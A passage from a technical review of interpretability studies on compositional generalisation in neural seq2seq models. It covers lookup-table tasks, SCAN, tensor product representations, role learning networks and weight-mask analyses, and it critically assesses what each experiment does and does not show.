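Baan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the current table from the encoder's hidden state and from the decoder's gates. They then reduced each set of units to a functional group, the top-ranked units that keep 95% of the classifier's accuracy. They also used the encoder's hidden state to predict the time step.

| Units | Predicted variable | Unguided: accuracy with all units | Unguided: group size | Guided: accuracy with all units | Guided: group size |
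|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder hidden state | current table | 98% | 35 | 100% | 2 |
| Decoder update gate | current table | 53% | 52 | 100% | 22.2 |
| Decoder reset gate | current table | 52% | 44 | 100% | 20.8 |
| Encoder hidden state | time step | 98% | 40 | 100% | 2 |

The classifier was 98% accurate on the unguided encoder, which is unsurprising because it was predicting an input label. The researchers had expected it to fail, reasoning that a model that memorises combinations would not need to represent single tables. The information is available in both kinds of encoder to almost the same extent, but the number of units the classifier needs differs.

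Two units can distinguish all eight tables if each table produces a different pair of values, such as (0.9, −0.5) and (0.2, 0.7), because a linear classifier can divide a plane into eight regions. The pair would encode which table is current but would not contain a separable part for each table. Silencing one of the two units would probably make the model confuse several tables, unlike silencing a "current table" unit in the layer that Liška and colleagues designed by hand.

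The small group may also have a simpler cause than specialisation. Ulmer and colleagues found that SCAN encoders with attention, which need to store less about earlier words, give more weight to the current word than encoders without it. Guidance strengthens this effect by training the decoder to attend to each word at its own position.

Korrel observed that unguided lookup-table models instead gather the relevant information in the encoder's last state, and that the decoder often attends only to that state. Their hidden state must therefore hold the input string and both tables at once, and a classifier may need more units to separate the current table from the rest. If so, the guided encoder's group has only two units because that encoder has little to store.

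The result for the time step follows the same pattern. Baan and colleagues consider counting essential to a compositional solution, but with inputs of at most three words, it requires little more than distinguishing the second position from the third. They do not report whether the two units for the time step are the same as the two for the current table.

In the decoder's gates, the guided and unguided models differ in classifier accuracy as well as group size. The unguided classifier is right 53% of the time, compared with 12.5% for always guessing the most common table, so the unguided gates contain partial information about which table is due. The group sizes are not directly comparable, because the unguided group of 52 units only had to reach about 50% accuracy, while the guided group had to reach 95%.

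The perfect score for the guided gates follows almost directly from the training signal. In Hupkes and colleagues' design, the decoder's input combines the previous output with the context vector, which is the attention-weighted average of encoder states. When guidance works, this vector is nearly identical to the encoder state for the current table, from which a classifier can predict the table perfectly. The gates thus receive the table's identity as part of their input, whereas an unguided decoder has to infer which table to apply. Baan and colleagues conclude that the guided decoder uses the table to perform its operations. The gate values show that the table affects how the decoder updates its state, but they don't show which gates, if any, carry out the lookup for table 1.

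Baan and colleagues also measured how often each gate was almost closed (below 0.1) or almost open (above 0.9). The update gates of unguided models were mostly closed in both encoder and decoder, so these units rarely took in new information. Most were also closed in guided encoders, though with many outliers, and some were often open in guided decoders. The researchers suggest that these open gates let in the input that matters at the current step. That is plausible, but the measurement doesn't show which inputs open a gate, so it can't link a gate to a particular table.

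On average, 93% of the units in the guided models' functional groups were also among the 5% of units with the strongest weights. When Baan and colleagues plotted only the strongest 1% of connections, these were concentrated in a few units in the guided models but not in the unguided ones. They consider it very likely that the group units play an essential role. However, a strongly connected unit may affect the processing of every table equally, and they did not adjust the weights for how active each unit is.

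### Exchanging components between models

For a more direct test, Baan and colleagues moved a component from one kind of model into the other and froze it. They then retrained the rest of the receiving model with its original procedure for up to 100 epochs (passes through the training data). Some retraining is unavoidable because the units of two separately trained networks do not correspond to one another. If a guided model cannot recover with an unguided component in place, that part of the model presumably matters for composing tables.

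The components included the embeddings, which turn each symbol into a vector, the input weights ($W$ in the GRU equations) and the recurrent weights ($U$). These are the scores of guided models on new compositions, each averaged over three models:

| Frozen component from an unguided model | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Whole encoder or decoder | 17% | 12% |
| Embeddings | 75% | 31% |
| Input weights | 89% | 60% |
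| Recurrent weights | 79% | 91% |
| None (original guided models) | 82% | 82% |

Replacing the whole encoder with an unguided one nearly destroyed the model's ability to compose tables. Replacing only the embeddings, input weights or recurrent weights did little harm, because the rest of the network could adapt. No single part of the encoder therefore contains everything that composition requires.

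In the decoder, the embeddings mattered most. They represent the symbol that the decoder has just written, which is the string that the next table has to transform. Baan and colleagues also found that guided models have larger decoder embedding weights than unguided ones in eight rows, which presumably correspond to the eight 3-bit strings. Unguided embeddings may therefore carry only a weak signal of the previous output. Of the study's findings, these come closest to locating function application, but they show only where the argument of the lookup enters the decoder, not where the decoder looks up the answer.

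Two of the exchanges raised accuracy above the original guided models' scores. Baan and colleagues suggest that a frozen component may act as regularisation, or that the attention loss gives some components an unhelpful training signal. The extra training could also explain the gains, since the modified models trained for up to 100 further epochs, and Baan and colleagues report no guided model retrained for the same time with its own components. The gains are also small for an average over three models whose original scores ranged from 69% to 97%. The score of 91% with unguided recurrent weights shows only that the other components can learn to work with a different set of recurrent weights, not that the decoder can do without them.

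Unguided models that were given a frozen encoder or decoder from a guided model, then retrained without guidance, scored only 2% on new compositions. A guided decoder evidently works with at least one encoder, the one it trained with, so a solution existed. Ordinary training failed to find it even when the encoder or decoder was already supplied. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the guided decoder contains a reusable lookup procedure.

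### Keeping only the strongly connected units

Baan and colleagues then kept only the most strongly connected 5% of units in the encoder and decoder of the guided models, about 26 units in each. Accuracy on new compositions fell from 82.3% to 12.4%. After 20 epochs of retraining, it rose to 92.5%.

Baan and colleagues conclude that a very small subset of units is enough to solve the task after retraining, and that the weakly connected units play no crucial role. Without retraining, the network scored 12.4% once the weakly connected units were removed, so by that measure the strongly connected units were not sufficient in the original network. They accept that some of the functionality was spread over the weakly connected units. Part of the drop could also be a side effect of the method, since removing 486 units at once also removes any constant values that the remaining units depended on.

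The 92.5% was measured on a new, smaller network that started with good weights and was trained further with attention targets. It shows that 26 units per layer can implement a solution, but not that those units implemented it in the original network. The study doesn't report retraining 26 randomly chosen units, which would show whether the strongly connected ones had any advantage, or removing only the strongly connected units, which would show whether the original network needed them.

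Hupkes and colleagues found that guided models need a certain hidden size to generalise well. Baan and colleagues ask why smaller models cannot learn the task when 26 units are enough to represent a solution. Perhaps a large hidden layer makes the solution easier to find during training, and most of the layer becomes dispensable afterwards.

### How much of the modularity claim survives

Baan and colleagues report as their main finding that guided networks are more modular, with small subsets of well-connected units "responsible for specific functions". The evidence supports the weaker claim that guided encoders concentrate information about the current table and the time step in far fewer units than unguided encoders do, at least as measured by an unregularised linear classifier.

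The experiments do not establish which units are causally responsible for a function. The encoder's label identifies a primitive, which is different from applying it, and Baan and colleagues never removed the two-unit group by itself. A suitable test would set those two units to the values they take for table 2 while the input names table 1, and leave the rest of a guided model alone. If the model then applied table 2, the pair would control which table it uses. If nothing changed, the other 510 units would probably contain the same information. Even a successful test would not show where in the decoder each table's eight answers are stored.

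A different intervention gives better evidence for a reusable lookup step. Guided models are trained on inputs with at most two tables, and their accuracy collapses when a third is added. Korrel replaced the attention weights of trained guided models with the correct pattern at test time, changing nothing else, and the models could then handle much longer sequences of tables. Their decoders must therefore be able to apply whichever table the attention selects, even at positions later than any in training. The correct pattern also marks where the sequence ends, which gives some extra help, but it does not supply the answers to the lookups.

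This experiment supports a separation between selecting a table, which the attention mechanism does, and applying it, which the decoder does. Both are components of the architecture rather than groups of units that formed during training. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) argues that attention in recurrent models only routes data into one monolithic processing block, so any functional modules have to emerge inside that block. In a guided model, the same GRU decoder performs the lookups for all eight tables, and Baan and colleagues did not try to separate one table's lookup from another's. Selectivity between primitives, such as disabling table 1 while leaving table 2 intact, therefore remains untested.

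Guidance is harder to interpret in SCAN. Korrel trained models to attend to the verb or direction that each action comes from, such as "left" for LTURN and "jump" for JUMP. On the length split, unguided models scored 8.31% and guided models scored 13.43%. Models given the correct attention during both training and testing scored 100%.

The perfect score is partly due to the supplied attention pattern, which already carries out "around". For "jump around left", the correct pattern alternates between "left" and "jump" four times. Korrel concludes that guidance moves much of the difficulty from producing outputs to producing attention. On the add-jump split, even the correct pattern raised accuracy to only 0.06%, because the decoder had never learned to use "jump" inside a longer command, even when attention directed it to that word.

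### Composing without attention labels

Attentive guidance requires someone to know the correct attention pattern in advance. Korrel, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Transcoding compositionally*, replaced these labels with a new architecture called seq2attn, which limits what the decoder can receive:

1. The encoder reads the input as usual.
2. An additional recurrent network, the transcoder, starts from the encoder's last state and selects one input word at each step.
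3. The decoder receives only that word's embedding, which contains no information about the neighbouring words, together with its own previous output.
4. The model multiplies the decoder's hidden state by the word's embedding, coordinate by coordinate, so that the selected word has a strong effect on the step.

The decoder starts from a fixed vector learned in training, so it receives no summary of the whole input. It cannot store an answer for the phrase "t1 t2" as a whole unless the transcoder's selection of words somehow encodes the phrase.

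Ten seq2attn models all scored 100% on held-out inputs, held-out compositions and held-out tables, while standard models with attention averaged 38%, 43% and 8%. In Korrel's thesis, seq2attn also scored 100% on new compositions, while the standard model scored 0%. However, seq2attn scored only 0.55% on inputs with three tables, often because it stopped too early.

The success depended on combining the restrictions. With only the transcoder and the bare word embeddings, a model scored 100% on held-out inputs and held-out compositions, but 41% on held-out tables and 0% on new compositions. Adding the multiplication step gave an average of 66.67% on all four test sets, with a standard deviation of 47.14. Two perfect runs and one complete failure would produce these figures. The full model, which must also select a single word, scored 100% on every test set.

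Korrel and colleagues also tested whether the model tends to apply rules rather than memorised answers. They changed the correct answer for three of the eight inputs to "t1 t2", so that a model could learn those three only as exceptions. Between the fifth and fifteenth epochs, seq2attn models gave the rule-based answer for up to all eight inputs, and they memorised the three exceptions only later. The standard models showed no comparable phase. A trained network can therefore hold both a general procedure and a few stored answers, so a search for the components that handle "t1 t2" might find either, depending on the input string.

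Korrel infers from plots of seq2attn's attention on SCAN that the transcoder interprets modifiers such as "twice" and "after", while the decoder receives a series of basic words and translates them into actions. The division is not exact, since in commands joined by a conjunction the transcoder often moves on to the next part while the decoder still has an action to finish. Neither study removed or altered components of the transcoder to check the interpretation.

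The design does make errors easier to trace. When the training data contained no examples of "around right", seq2attn scored 36.23% on commands containing "jump around right", compared with 0.26% for the standard model. With 16 examples of "look around right" in training, seq2attn reached 81.78%. In most of its errors without such examples, the transcoder selected "around" where it should have selected "right", and the decoder wrote LTURN. In training, "around" had only ever occurred with "left", so the model had apparently learned to treat the two words as interchangeable. Korrel compared the input embeddings of "around" and "left" but found no clear evidence that they were similar.

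## Separating words from their structural roles in SCAN encoders

A network can also keep two pieces of information apart by giving each its own direction in the encoding, meaning a particular pattern of values across all the units. If an encoder represented "jump" and its position in the command this way, no unit would encode only "jump". Silencing a few units would damage the information about several words, but subtracting the right pattern would remove one word and leave the others intact.

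### Adding up words and their roles

Paul Smolensky's tensor product representation, from 1990, makes this idea precise. It divides a sequence into fillers, which here are the words, and roles, such as "first word" and "second word". Every filler and every role has a vector. To bind a filler $f$ to a role $r$, one multiplies each number in $f$ by each number in $r$, which gives a matrix $f \otimes r$ with the entries $f_i r_j$. The representation of the whole sequence is the sum of these matrices:

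$$\text{TPR}(S) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t \otimes r_t.$$

Suppose that "jump" is (1, 2), "twice" is (3, −1), the role "first" is (0.6, 0.8) and the role "second" is (0.8, −0.6). Then "jump twice" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\1.2&1.6\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2.4&-1.8\\-0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3.0&-1.0\\0.4&2.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both words contribute to all four numbers in the matrix, but each word can still be recovered. Multiplying the matrix by the vector for "first" gives (1, 2), which is "jump", and multiplying it by the vector for "second" gives (3, −1), which is "twice". The recovery is exact because the two role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. Setting the top left number to 0, as ablating one unit would, damages both words, changing the recovered vectors to (−0.8, 2) and (0.6, −1).

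In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) looked for these representations in ordinary recurrent networks. They trained GRU encoder-decoders on sequences of up to six digits, chose a set of roles by hand, and fitted a tensor product representation to the encoder's last state. To judge the fit, they gave the trained decoder this approximation in place of the real encoding and counted the correct outputs, a measure they call substitution accuracy.

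The best roles depended on the task. In networks that copy their input, roles that count positions from the left gave 87%, and roles that count from the right gave 11%. In networks that reverse their input, the same schemes gave 6% and 99%. Networks that sort the digits do not need the original order, and giving every digit the same role was enough for 89%. The representation is then a "bag of words", which records the digits but not their order.

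### How a role learning network works

This method requires a correct guess about the roles, and for SCAN no good guess is obvious. Knowing that "twice" is the fourth word, for example, does not tell the decoder what to repeat. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, therefore trained a second network, called ROLE, to find the roles:

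1. The researchers freeze a trained SCAN model and store the encoder's last hidden state $h(S)$ for each command $S$.
2. ROLE contains an LSTM that reads the command and assigns each word a set of positive weights $a_t$, which sum to one, over 50 role vectors. The word's role is the weighted average of these vectors, $r_t = R a_t$, where the columns of $R$ are the role vectors.
3. ROLE binds each word's vector to its role and adds up the results.
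4. A linear map $W$ turns the sum into a vector of the same size as the encoder's state:

$$\hat{h}(S) = W\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t \otimes r_t\Big).$$

5. Training adjusts the word vectors, the role vectors, the LSTM and $W$ to reduce the squared distance between $\hat{h}(S)$ and $h(S)$.
6. The frozen decoder receives $\hat{h}(S)$ instead of $h(S)$, and the researchers count how often it writes the correct actions.

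A penalty during training pushes ROLE to assign one role to each word. One term adds up $a(1-a)$ over all the weights. For each word, this sum is 0 when a single role has all the weight and 0.5 when two roles share it equally. Another term penalizes giving two words in the same command the same role.

Soulos and colleagues first tried ROLE on two encoders they designed as tensor product representations, so they knew the correct roles. ROLE perfectly recovered roles that were positions from the left. When the roles were positions in a tree, substitution accuracy was 98.61%, nearly equal to the original model's 98.62%, but the recovered roles scored only 0.815 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. An approximation can therefore be accurate even when its roles differ from the encoder's.

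### The roles in a SCAN encoder

The SCAN model was a GRU with 100 hidden units and no attention, so everything the decoder knew about a command came from one vector. It scored 98.47% on the random split. Averaged over three runs of the analysis, the substitution accuracies were:

| Roles | Substitution accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned, weighted mixture for each word | 94.83% |
| Learned, one role per word, vectors refitted | 92.44% |
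| Learned, one role per word, no refitting | 81.71% |
| The words immediately before and after | 44.00% |
| Position from both ends | 10.72% |
| Position from the right | 6.96% |
| Position from the left | 6.68% |
| Same role for every word | 4.52% |
| Position in a tree | 4.31% |

Restricting each word to one role and refitting the vectors lowered performance by only about 2 points. This is the most informative result because a mixture of 50 roles can vary continuously and could carry extra information about the context, which a single role can't.

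In the analysis that Soulos and colleagues examined closely, ROLE used only 16 of the 50 available roles. With SCAN's 13 words, that allows at most 13 × 16 = 208 word-role pairs. When sums of the vectors for these pairs replaced the encodings, the decoder still got most commands right. This would not work if the encoder gave each of the 20,910 commands an unrelated code. The number of roles doesn't explain the success, because a scheme that defines a word's role by its two neighbours gives "left" alone up to 35 roles but reached only 44%.

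The researchers then wrote 47 rules by hand to describe how ROLE assigns the roles. The rules reproduced all the roles in 98.7% of commands. For "jump around left after walk thrice", they give:

| Word | Role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| jump | 11 | first word of the part before "after" |
| around | 36 | second-to-last word of that part |
| left | 8 | last word of that part |
| after | 17 | no other word has role 17 |
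| walk | 4 | second-to-last word of the part following "after" |
| thrice | 46 | last word of that part |

The role numbers are arbitrary labels. Role 17 occurs only in commands with "after", and role 30 occurs only with the word "and", so the decoder could use these roles to determine how many parts the command has and what order to carry them out in.

Most of the other roles describe positions, not grammatical functions. Role 8 belongs to "left" in this example, but it would belong to "twice" in "run left twice after walk". Recording the last word is useful because "twice" and "thrice" can only come at the end of a part. But "twice" has no single direction in this scheme. In commands with "after", it has one vector for role 8 and another for role 46.

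The separation of words from roles is also weaker than the formula suggests. The word vectors have 100 numbers and the role vectors 50, which makes them long enough for $W$ to turn each of the 208 word-role pairs into any vector. The vectors for "jump" in role 10 and "jump" in role 11 could then have nothing in common. The substitution test shows that the words' contributions add up, but it doesn't show that the encoder reuses one representation of "jump" in every role. A stricter test would leave a pair such as "jump" in role 10 out of ROLE's training and check whether the approximation still works for commands that contain it.

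### Editing one word in an encoding

If the contributions add up, it should be possible to replace one word inside the encoding. In the "jump twice" example above, suppose that "thrice" is (−1, 2). Subtracting the matrix for "twice" in second place and adding the one for "thrice" gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}3.0&-1.0\\0.4&2.2\end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix}-0.2&1.4\\2.8&0.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

All four numbers change, but multiplying by the vector for "first" still gives exactly (1, 2), or "jump".

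Soulos and colleagues made such edits to the real encodings of the SCAN model. In one example, they started from "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice", which requires 13 actions, and replaced "run" with "look", "jump" with "walk", "left" with "right", "twice" with "thrice", and "opposite" with "around", one after another. The decoder wrote the correct actions after every edit. The final encoding corresponded to "look right thrice after walk around right thrice", which requires 30 actions. Replacing "twice" changed only the number of repetitions in one half of the command, as one would want from a separable part. The researchers didn't replace "and" or "after", because these words affect the roles of too many others.

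These edits are less independent of the substitution test than they seem. When a new word changed the roles of other words, the researchers updated those as well. An edit that turns command $S$ into command $S'$ therefore produces

$$h(S) - \hat{h}(S) + \hat{h}(S') = \hat{h}(S') + \big(h(S) - \hat{h}(S)\big).$$

The edited encoding equals ROLE's approximation of the new command's encoding, $\hat{h}(S')$, plus the approximation error from the old one. The substitution test had already shown that the decoder usually handles $\hat{h}(S')$, so the edits add only that it tolerates the leftover error. They don't show how the decoder repeats an action once it has read "twice" from the encoding. Soulos and colleagues leave which operations the network performs to future work.

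The larger limitation is that the experiment used the random split, which the model already solves, so the results show only how an encoder represents familiar combinations. The encoder could treat "jump" like "walk" because it had seen both words in every position. On the add-jump split, it would have seen "jump" only alone, and it could represent the other verbs as a sum of words and roles and still fail completely on "jump twice".

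ROLE could help locate that failure. A researcher could train a GRU on the add-jump split, take its encoding of "walk twice", subtract the vector for "walk" in its role, and add the vector for "jump" in the same role. If the decoder then produced JUMP JUMP, the fault would lie in how the encoder represents "jump" alongside other words. However, the vector for "jump" in that role would have to come from separately learned word and role vectors, so ROLE would need much shorter vectors that force the pairs to share structure. Soulos and colleagues suspect that handling new combinations requires a simple set of roles, and that the complexity of their 47 rules may help explain why such models fail on those combinations.

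### Building the separation into the model

Other researchers forced models to separate words from structure and measured whether the models then generalised better. Their add-jump scores, from 2019 to 2021, are now of historical interest, but the comparisons between versions of the same model are still useful evidence about whether the separation causes better generalisation.

Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, gave their model two streams. In the semantic stream, each word $x_j$ has a vector $m_j = W_m x_j$ that contains nothing about the other words. In the syntactic stream, a bidirectional LSTM describes each word only by what comes before and after it. The decoder uses the syntactic stream to compute its attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, but it chooses the action from the semantic vectors alone:

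$$d_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} m_j.$$

The surrounding words can therefore affect which word the decoder attends to but not how it translates that word. The decoder translates "jump" as JUMP in "jump twice" because the word has the same semantic vector there as when it stands alone.

Over 25 runs on the add-jump split, the median accuracy was 91.0%. The mean was lower, at 78.4%, because a few runs failed badly while most were nearly perfect. When Russin and colleagues let an LSTM add context to the semantic vectors, the mean fell to 42.3% over five runs. It was 88.7% when they kept the semantic vectors free of context but also let syntactic information reach the output. Strict separation is therefore unnecessary as long as each word has a context-free vector available. The researchers suggest that direct translation was easier for the model, which made little use of the extra information.

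Li, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions*, gave every word a function embedding and a primitive embedding, each of eight numbers. The function embeddings go into an LSTM encoder-decoder that outputs only attention weights. These weights select from the primitive embeddings, and a single layer turns the selected embedding into an action. A penalty on large embedding values and random noise added during training make it harder for the embeddings to encode fine distinctions between words. The decoder doesn't receive its previous action, since that would reveal which primitive it had selected.

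The researchers trained versions of the model without some of these features, five times each:

| Version | Add-jump accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Full model | 98.8 ± 1.4 |
| No restriction on primitive embeddings | 79.8 ± 11.3 |
| Decoder receives its previous action | 68.8 ± 15.0 |
| One embedding for both purposes | 63.4 ± 36.3 |
| No restriction on function embeddings | 29.5 ± 36.3 |
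| No restriction on either | 14.1 ± 23.2 |

The last row shows that two separate embeddings are not enough. The architecture allows "jump" and "walk" to have different function embeddings, so a model could learn that "jump" never comes with a modifier. The penalty and the noise favour giving all verbs nearly the same function embedding, because the model can solve the training commands without using that embedding to tell verbs apart. Separating the embeddings helps when the model also has to discard information that would let it treat "jump" as a special case. The standard deviations are large, though, so the order of the middle rows is uncertain.

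Because the attention weights in this design depend only on the function embeddings, exchanging the primitive embeddings of "jump" and "walk" in a trained model would exchange JUMP and WALK in its outputs and leave the structure of the outputs unchanged. In ordinary networks, researchers have to establish this kind of selectivity by experiment. The design does not guarantee similar selectivity for modifiers, because "twice", "around" and "after" all act through the LSTM that produces the attention weights, and none of them has a separate component.

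Both models still fail when the difficulty is in the modifiers. On the length split, Russin and colleagues' model scored 15.2% and Li and colleagues' model scored 20.3%, no better than Lake and Baroni's best ordinary recurrent model.

### Teaching a transformer to track repetitions

Jiang and Bansal (2021), in *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks*, transferred the two embeddings to a transformer. The model scored 95.82% on add-jump, but only 7.66%, 3.25% and 6.12% on three maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits. These splits keep the frequencies of individual words similar in training and test but make the combinations as different as possible. In the first split, for instance, the training set contains "jump around left thrice" but no command of the form "jump around left twice".

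Given "jump around left twice", the transformer often wrongly wrote the actions for "jump around left thrice", "jump around left" or "jump opposite left twice". It sometimes turned and jumped 11 times, one short of the 12 that "jump around left thrice" requires. Jiang and Bansal conclude that the model had learned "jump opposite left thrice" and similar phrases as wholes and matched each new phrase to a familiar one. A model can therefore separate the verb from the rest of a command without separating the modifiers from one another.

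They responded with two extra output sequences, which the model has to predict together with the actions. One counts down the repetitions that remain, and the other counts down the steps within each repetition. For "walk left thrice" they are:

| Actions | LTURN | WALK | LTURN | WALK | LTURN | WALK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitions left | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps left in this repetition | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

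The first of these sequences is essentially the repetition label that a diagnostic classifier might be trained to predict from a decoder's hidden state. Here it is a training target, and the model feeds its own predictions back into the decoder at the next step. Like attentive guidance, the method uses knowledge of the grammar to produce the extra labels, though the model needs none at test time.

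With both sequences, the transformer averaged 99.9%, 90.1% and 98.2% on the MCD splits and 100% on the length split, up from 0%. On add-jump, which it could already nearly solve, it improved only to about 98%. On development data for the first MCD split, the model reached 15.98% with the count of repetitions alone, 43.21% with the count of steps alone, and 100% with both.

The model scored 97.80% on that development data when trained on only 418 commands, all accompanied by the two sequences. When Jiang and Bansal added the other 7,947 training commands without the sequences, the score fell to 72.73%. They believe the added commands strengthened the model's tendency to fit whole commands. Part of the drop could also come from the placeholder symbols that the model received for those commands but not at test time.

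These results show that training a model to track functions can make it generalise to new combinations of modifiers, an effect that separating words from structure did not have. But a model can solve add-jump without a built-in separation. Jiang and Bansal cite a score of 98.3% for T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter language model pretrained on large amounts of text. It also did badly on the MCD splits, scoring at most 16.8%. We can't tell from the add-jump score whether T5-11B learned a separation of its own.

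It is also unclear how much the transformer relies on its counts. In most of the 12 versions of the attention layer that predicts the first sequence, accuracy on the counts was nearly equal to accuracy on the actions, and in one version both were 51.43%. Jiang and Bansal infer that the actions depend on the counts, but a model that misread "twice" as "thrice" could get both wrong even if the actions didn't depend on the counts. A direct test would be to overwrite the count during decoding. If replacing a 0 with a 1 as the model began its last repetition made it repeat the phrase one extra time, that would show that the count controls the repetition.

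## Learning which weights each SCAN split needs

Two functions can use the same units but depend on different weights, so in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* Róbert Csordás, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Jürgen Schmidhuber looked for sub-functions among a network's individual weights. For several SCAN splits, they learned which weights of a trained network were enough to handle the split's training commands, then tested whether those weights could also handle its test commands.

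They compare units to wires, which carry information while the weights do the computing. In the update gate of a GRU, for example, the current word can open a unit through the input weights $W_z$, and the network's memory can open the same unit through the recurrent weights $U_z$. Suppose the word "left" acts through $W_z$ and the number of remaining repetitions acts through $U_z$. Ablating the unit would damage both functions, but removing the weights in $W_z$ that respond to "left" would damage only the first.

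### Training a mask on a frozen network

A mask has one entry per weight, which is 1 if the weight stays and 0 if the researcher removes it. The aim is to find a small set of weights with which the network can still do a chosen task. A network with 1,000 weights has $2^{1000}$ possible masks, far too many to try one by one, so Csordás and colleagues use gradient descent:

1. Train the network on the full problem and freeze its weights.
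2. Give each weight $w_i$ a number $l_i$, called a logit. The mask keeps the weight with probability $\sigma(l_i)$. Every logit starts at about 2.2, which gives a probability of 0.9.
3. At each training step, draw two random numbers $U_1$ and $U_2$ between 0 and 1 for each weight and compute

$$s_i = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\left(l_i - \log\frac{\log U_1}{\log U_2}\right)\right).$$

4. Round $s_i$ to 0 or 1 and multiply the weight by the result, $b_i$.
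5. Adjust the logits to reduce the loss on the chosen task plus a penalty, $\alpha\sum_i l_i$.
6. After training, keep the weights for which $\sigma(l_i) > 0.5$ and set the others to zero.

The formula in step 3, the Gumbel-sigmoid, gives each weight the intended probability of staying. The value $s_i$ exceeds 0.5 exactly when $U_2^{e^{l_i}} < U_1$. For a given $U_2$, this happens with probability $1 - U_2^{e^{l_i}}$, and averaging over $U_2$ gives

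$$1 - \frac{1}{e^{l_i}+1} = \sigma(l_i).$$

The temperature $\tau$ has no effect on this probability, and the researchers set it to 1.

Rounding causes a difficulty, because a small change in $s_i$ usually leaves the rounded value unchanged and gradient descent then has nothing to follow. The researchers solve this with a straight-through estimator:

$$b_i = [\mathbb{1}_{s_i>0.5} - s_i]_{\text{stop}} + s_i.$$

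The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{s_i>0.5}$ is 1 if $s_i$ exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The label "stop" means that the bracket counts as a constant when computing gradients. The network therefore runs with a mask of zeros and ones, while the logits receive the gradient of the smooth value $s_i$.

The researchers restrict the mask to zeros and ones because intermediate values could rescale the weights and so change the function the network computes. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) allows values between 0 and 1 during training, and can also mask whole neurons or layers. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) follows that method and converts the mask to zeros and ones at inference.

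The penalty pushes every logit down at the same rate, so the mask keeps a weight only if removing it would raise the task loss enough to offset the penalty. If the penalty's strength, $\alpha$, is too low, the masks keep unnecessary weights and two functions appear to share more weights than they do. If $\alpha$ is too high, the masks remove weights that the task needs. Csordás and colleagues choose $\alpha$ by training a mask on the full problem. They raise $\alpha$ until accuracy begins to fall, then lower it until the masked network performs adequately, for example at more than 95% of its original accuracy.

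The procedure gives consistent results, at least on an image classifier. When the researchers learned two masks separately for the same pair of image classes, the masks had an average intersection over union (IoU) of 93%. IoU is the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Intersection over minimum (IoM) divides by the size of the smaller mask instead, so it equals 1 whenever one mask contains the other.

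### Specialisation and reuse

Csordás and colleagues look for specialisation and reuse. A network shows specialisation if it uses different weights for very different functions, such as "twice" and "left". It shows reuse if it uses the same weights whenever it carries out the same function, such as "twice" in "jump twice" and "walk twice". They treat both as matters of degree. Generalising to new combinations requires reuse, although a network could reuse its weights without combining functions correctly.

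They first tested for specialisation with arithmetic. A network received two two-digit numbers and an instruction to add or multiply them modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same input and output units. The researchers trained an LSTM and a feedforward network, which has no recurrence, then learned one mask for each operation. They also inverted each mask, removing the weights it had kept and restoring the others.

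| Weights left in the network | LSTM: addition | LSTM: multiplication | Feedforward: addition | Feedforward: multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition mask | 100% | 3% | 100% | 0% |
| Addition mask inverted | 2% | 6% | 13% | 69% |
| Multiplication mask | 2% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Multiplication mask inverted | 1% | 2% | 20% | 17% |

Each mask supports only its own operation, which suggests specialisation. But removing the addition weights from the LSTM also destroys its ability to multiply, so multiplication must need some of the same weights. Most of the sharing is in the input and output layers, with less in the hidden layers.

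The errors also differ between the networks. With the addition mask, the feedforward network tends to add even when instructed to multiply. Csordás (2023) reports in his doctoral thesis, *Systematic Generalization in Connectionist Models*, that the LSTM in the same situation gives the sum 21% of the time and a number that is neither the sum nor the product 75% of the time. If the LSTM's adder were cleanly separated, it would have given the sum.

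In the test for reuse, a network had to add two pairs of numbers, $a+b$ and $c+d$, each with its own input and output units. The masks for the two pairs had few weights in common. Removing the weights for $a+b$ from the LSTM left it 2% accurate on $a+b$ and 100% accurate on $c+d$, so it had learned addition separately for each pair instead of sending both through one adder.

Part of this effect comes from the separate inputs and outputs, since no network can compute $a+b$ without the connections that bring in $a$ and $b$. The researchers therefore inverted the mask only in the hidden layers and gave the input and output layers a mask for the whole task. The LSTM then scored 16% on $a+b$ and 97% on $c+d$, so the duplication extends to the hidden layers. The result was less clear for the feedforward network, which scored 7% and 62%.

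Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is rare because routing information is hard to learn. To use one adder for both pairs of numbers, the network has to deliver the pairs to it in the same format, but the weights that move the numbers also transform them. The same problem would arise in sharing one mechanism for "twice" across different verbs.

They also checked that their method can detect sharing. They copied the input and output weights of one pair to the other, which made the pairs indistinguishable to the hidden layers. The masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers. This test is fairly easy, because mask training solves the same problem twice. In SCAN, however, the signals for "jump" and "walk" must differ somewhere, even in a network that reuses its weights.

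### One network, several masks

For SCAN, Csordás and colleagues used Lake and Baroni's two-layer LSTM and a transformer with three encoder layers, three decoder layers and four attention heads per layer. They trained each network on the random split for 25,000 steps, then froze its weights. The random split's training data covered most of SCAN's combinations, including those with "jump", so the frozen weights could solve the full problem.

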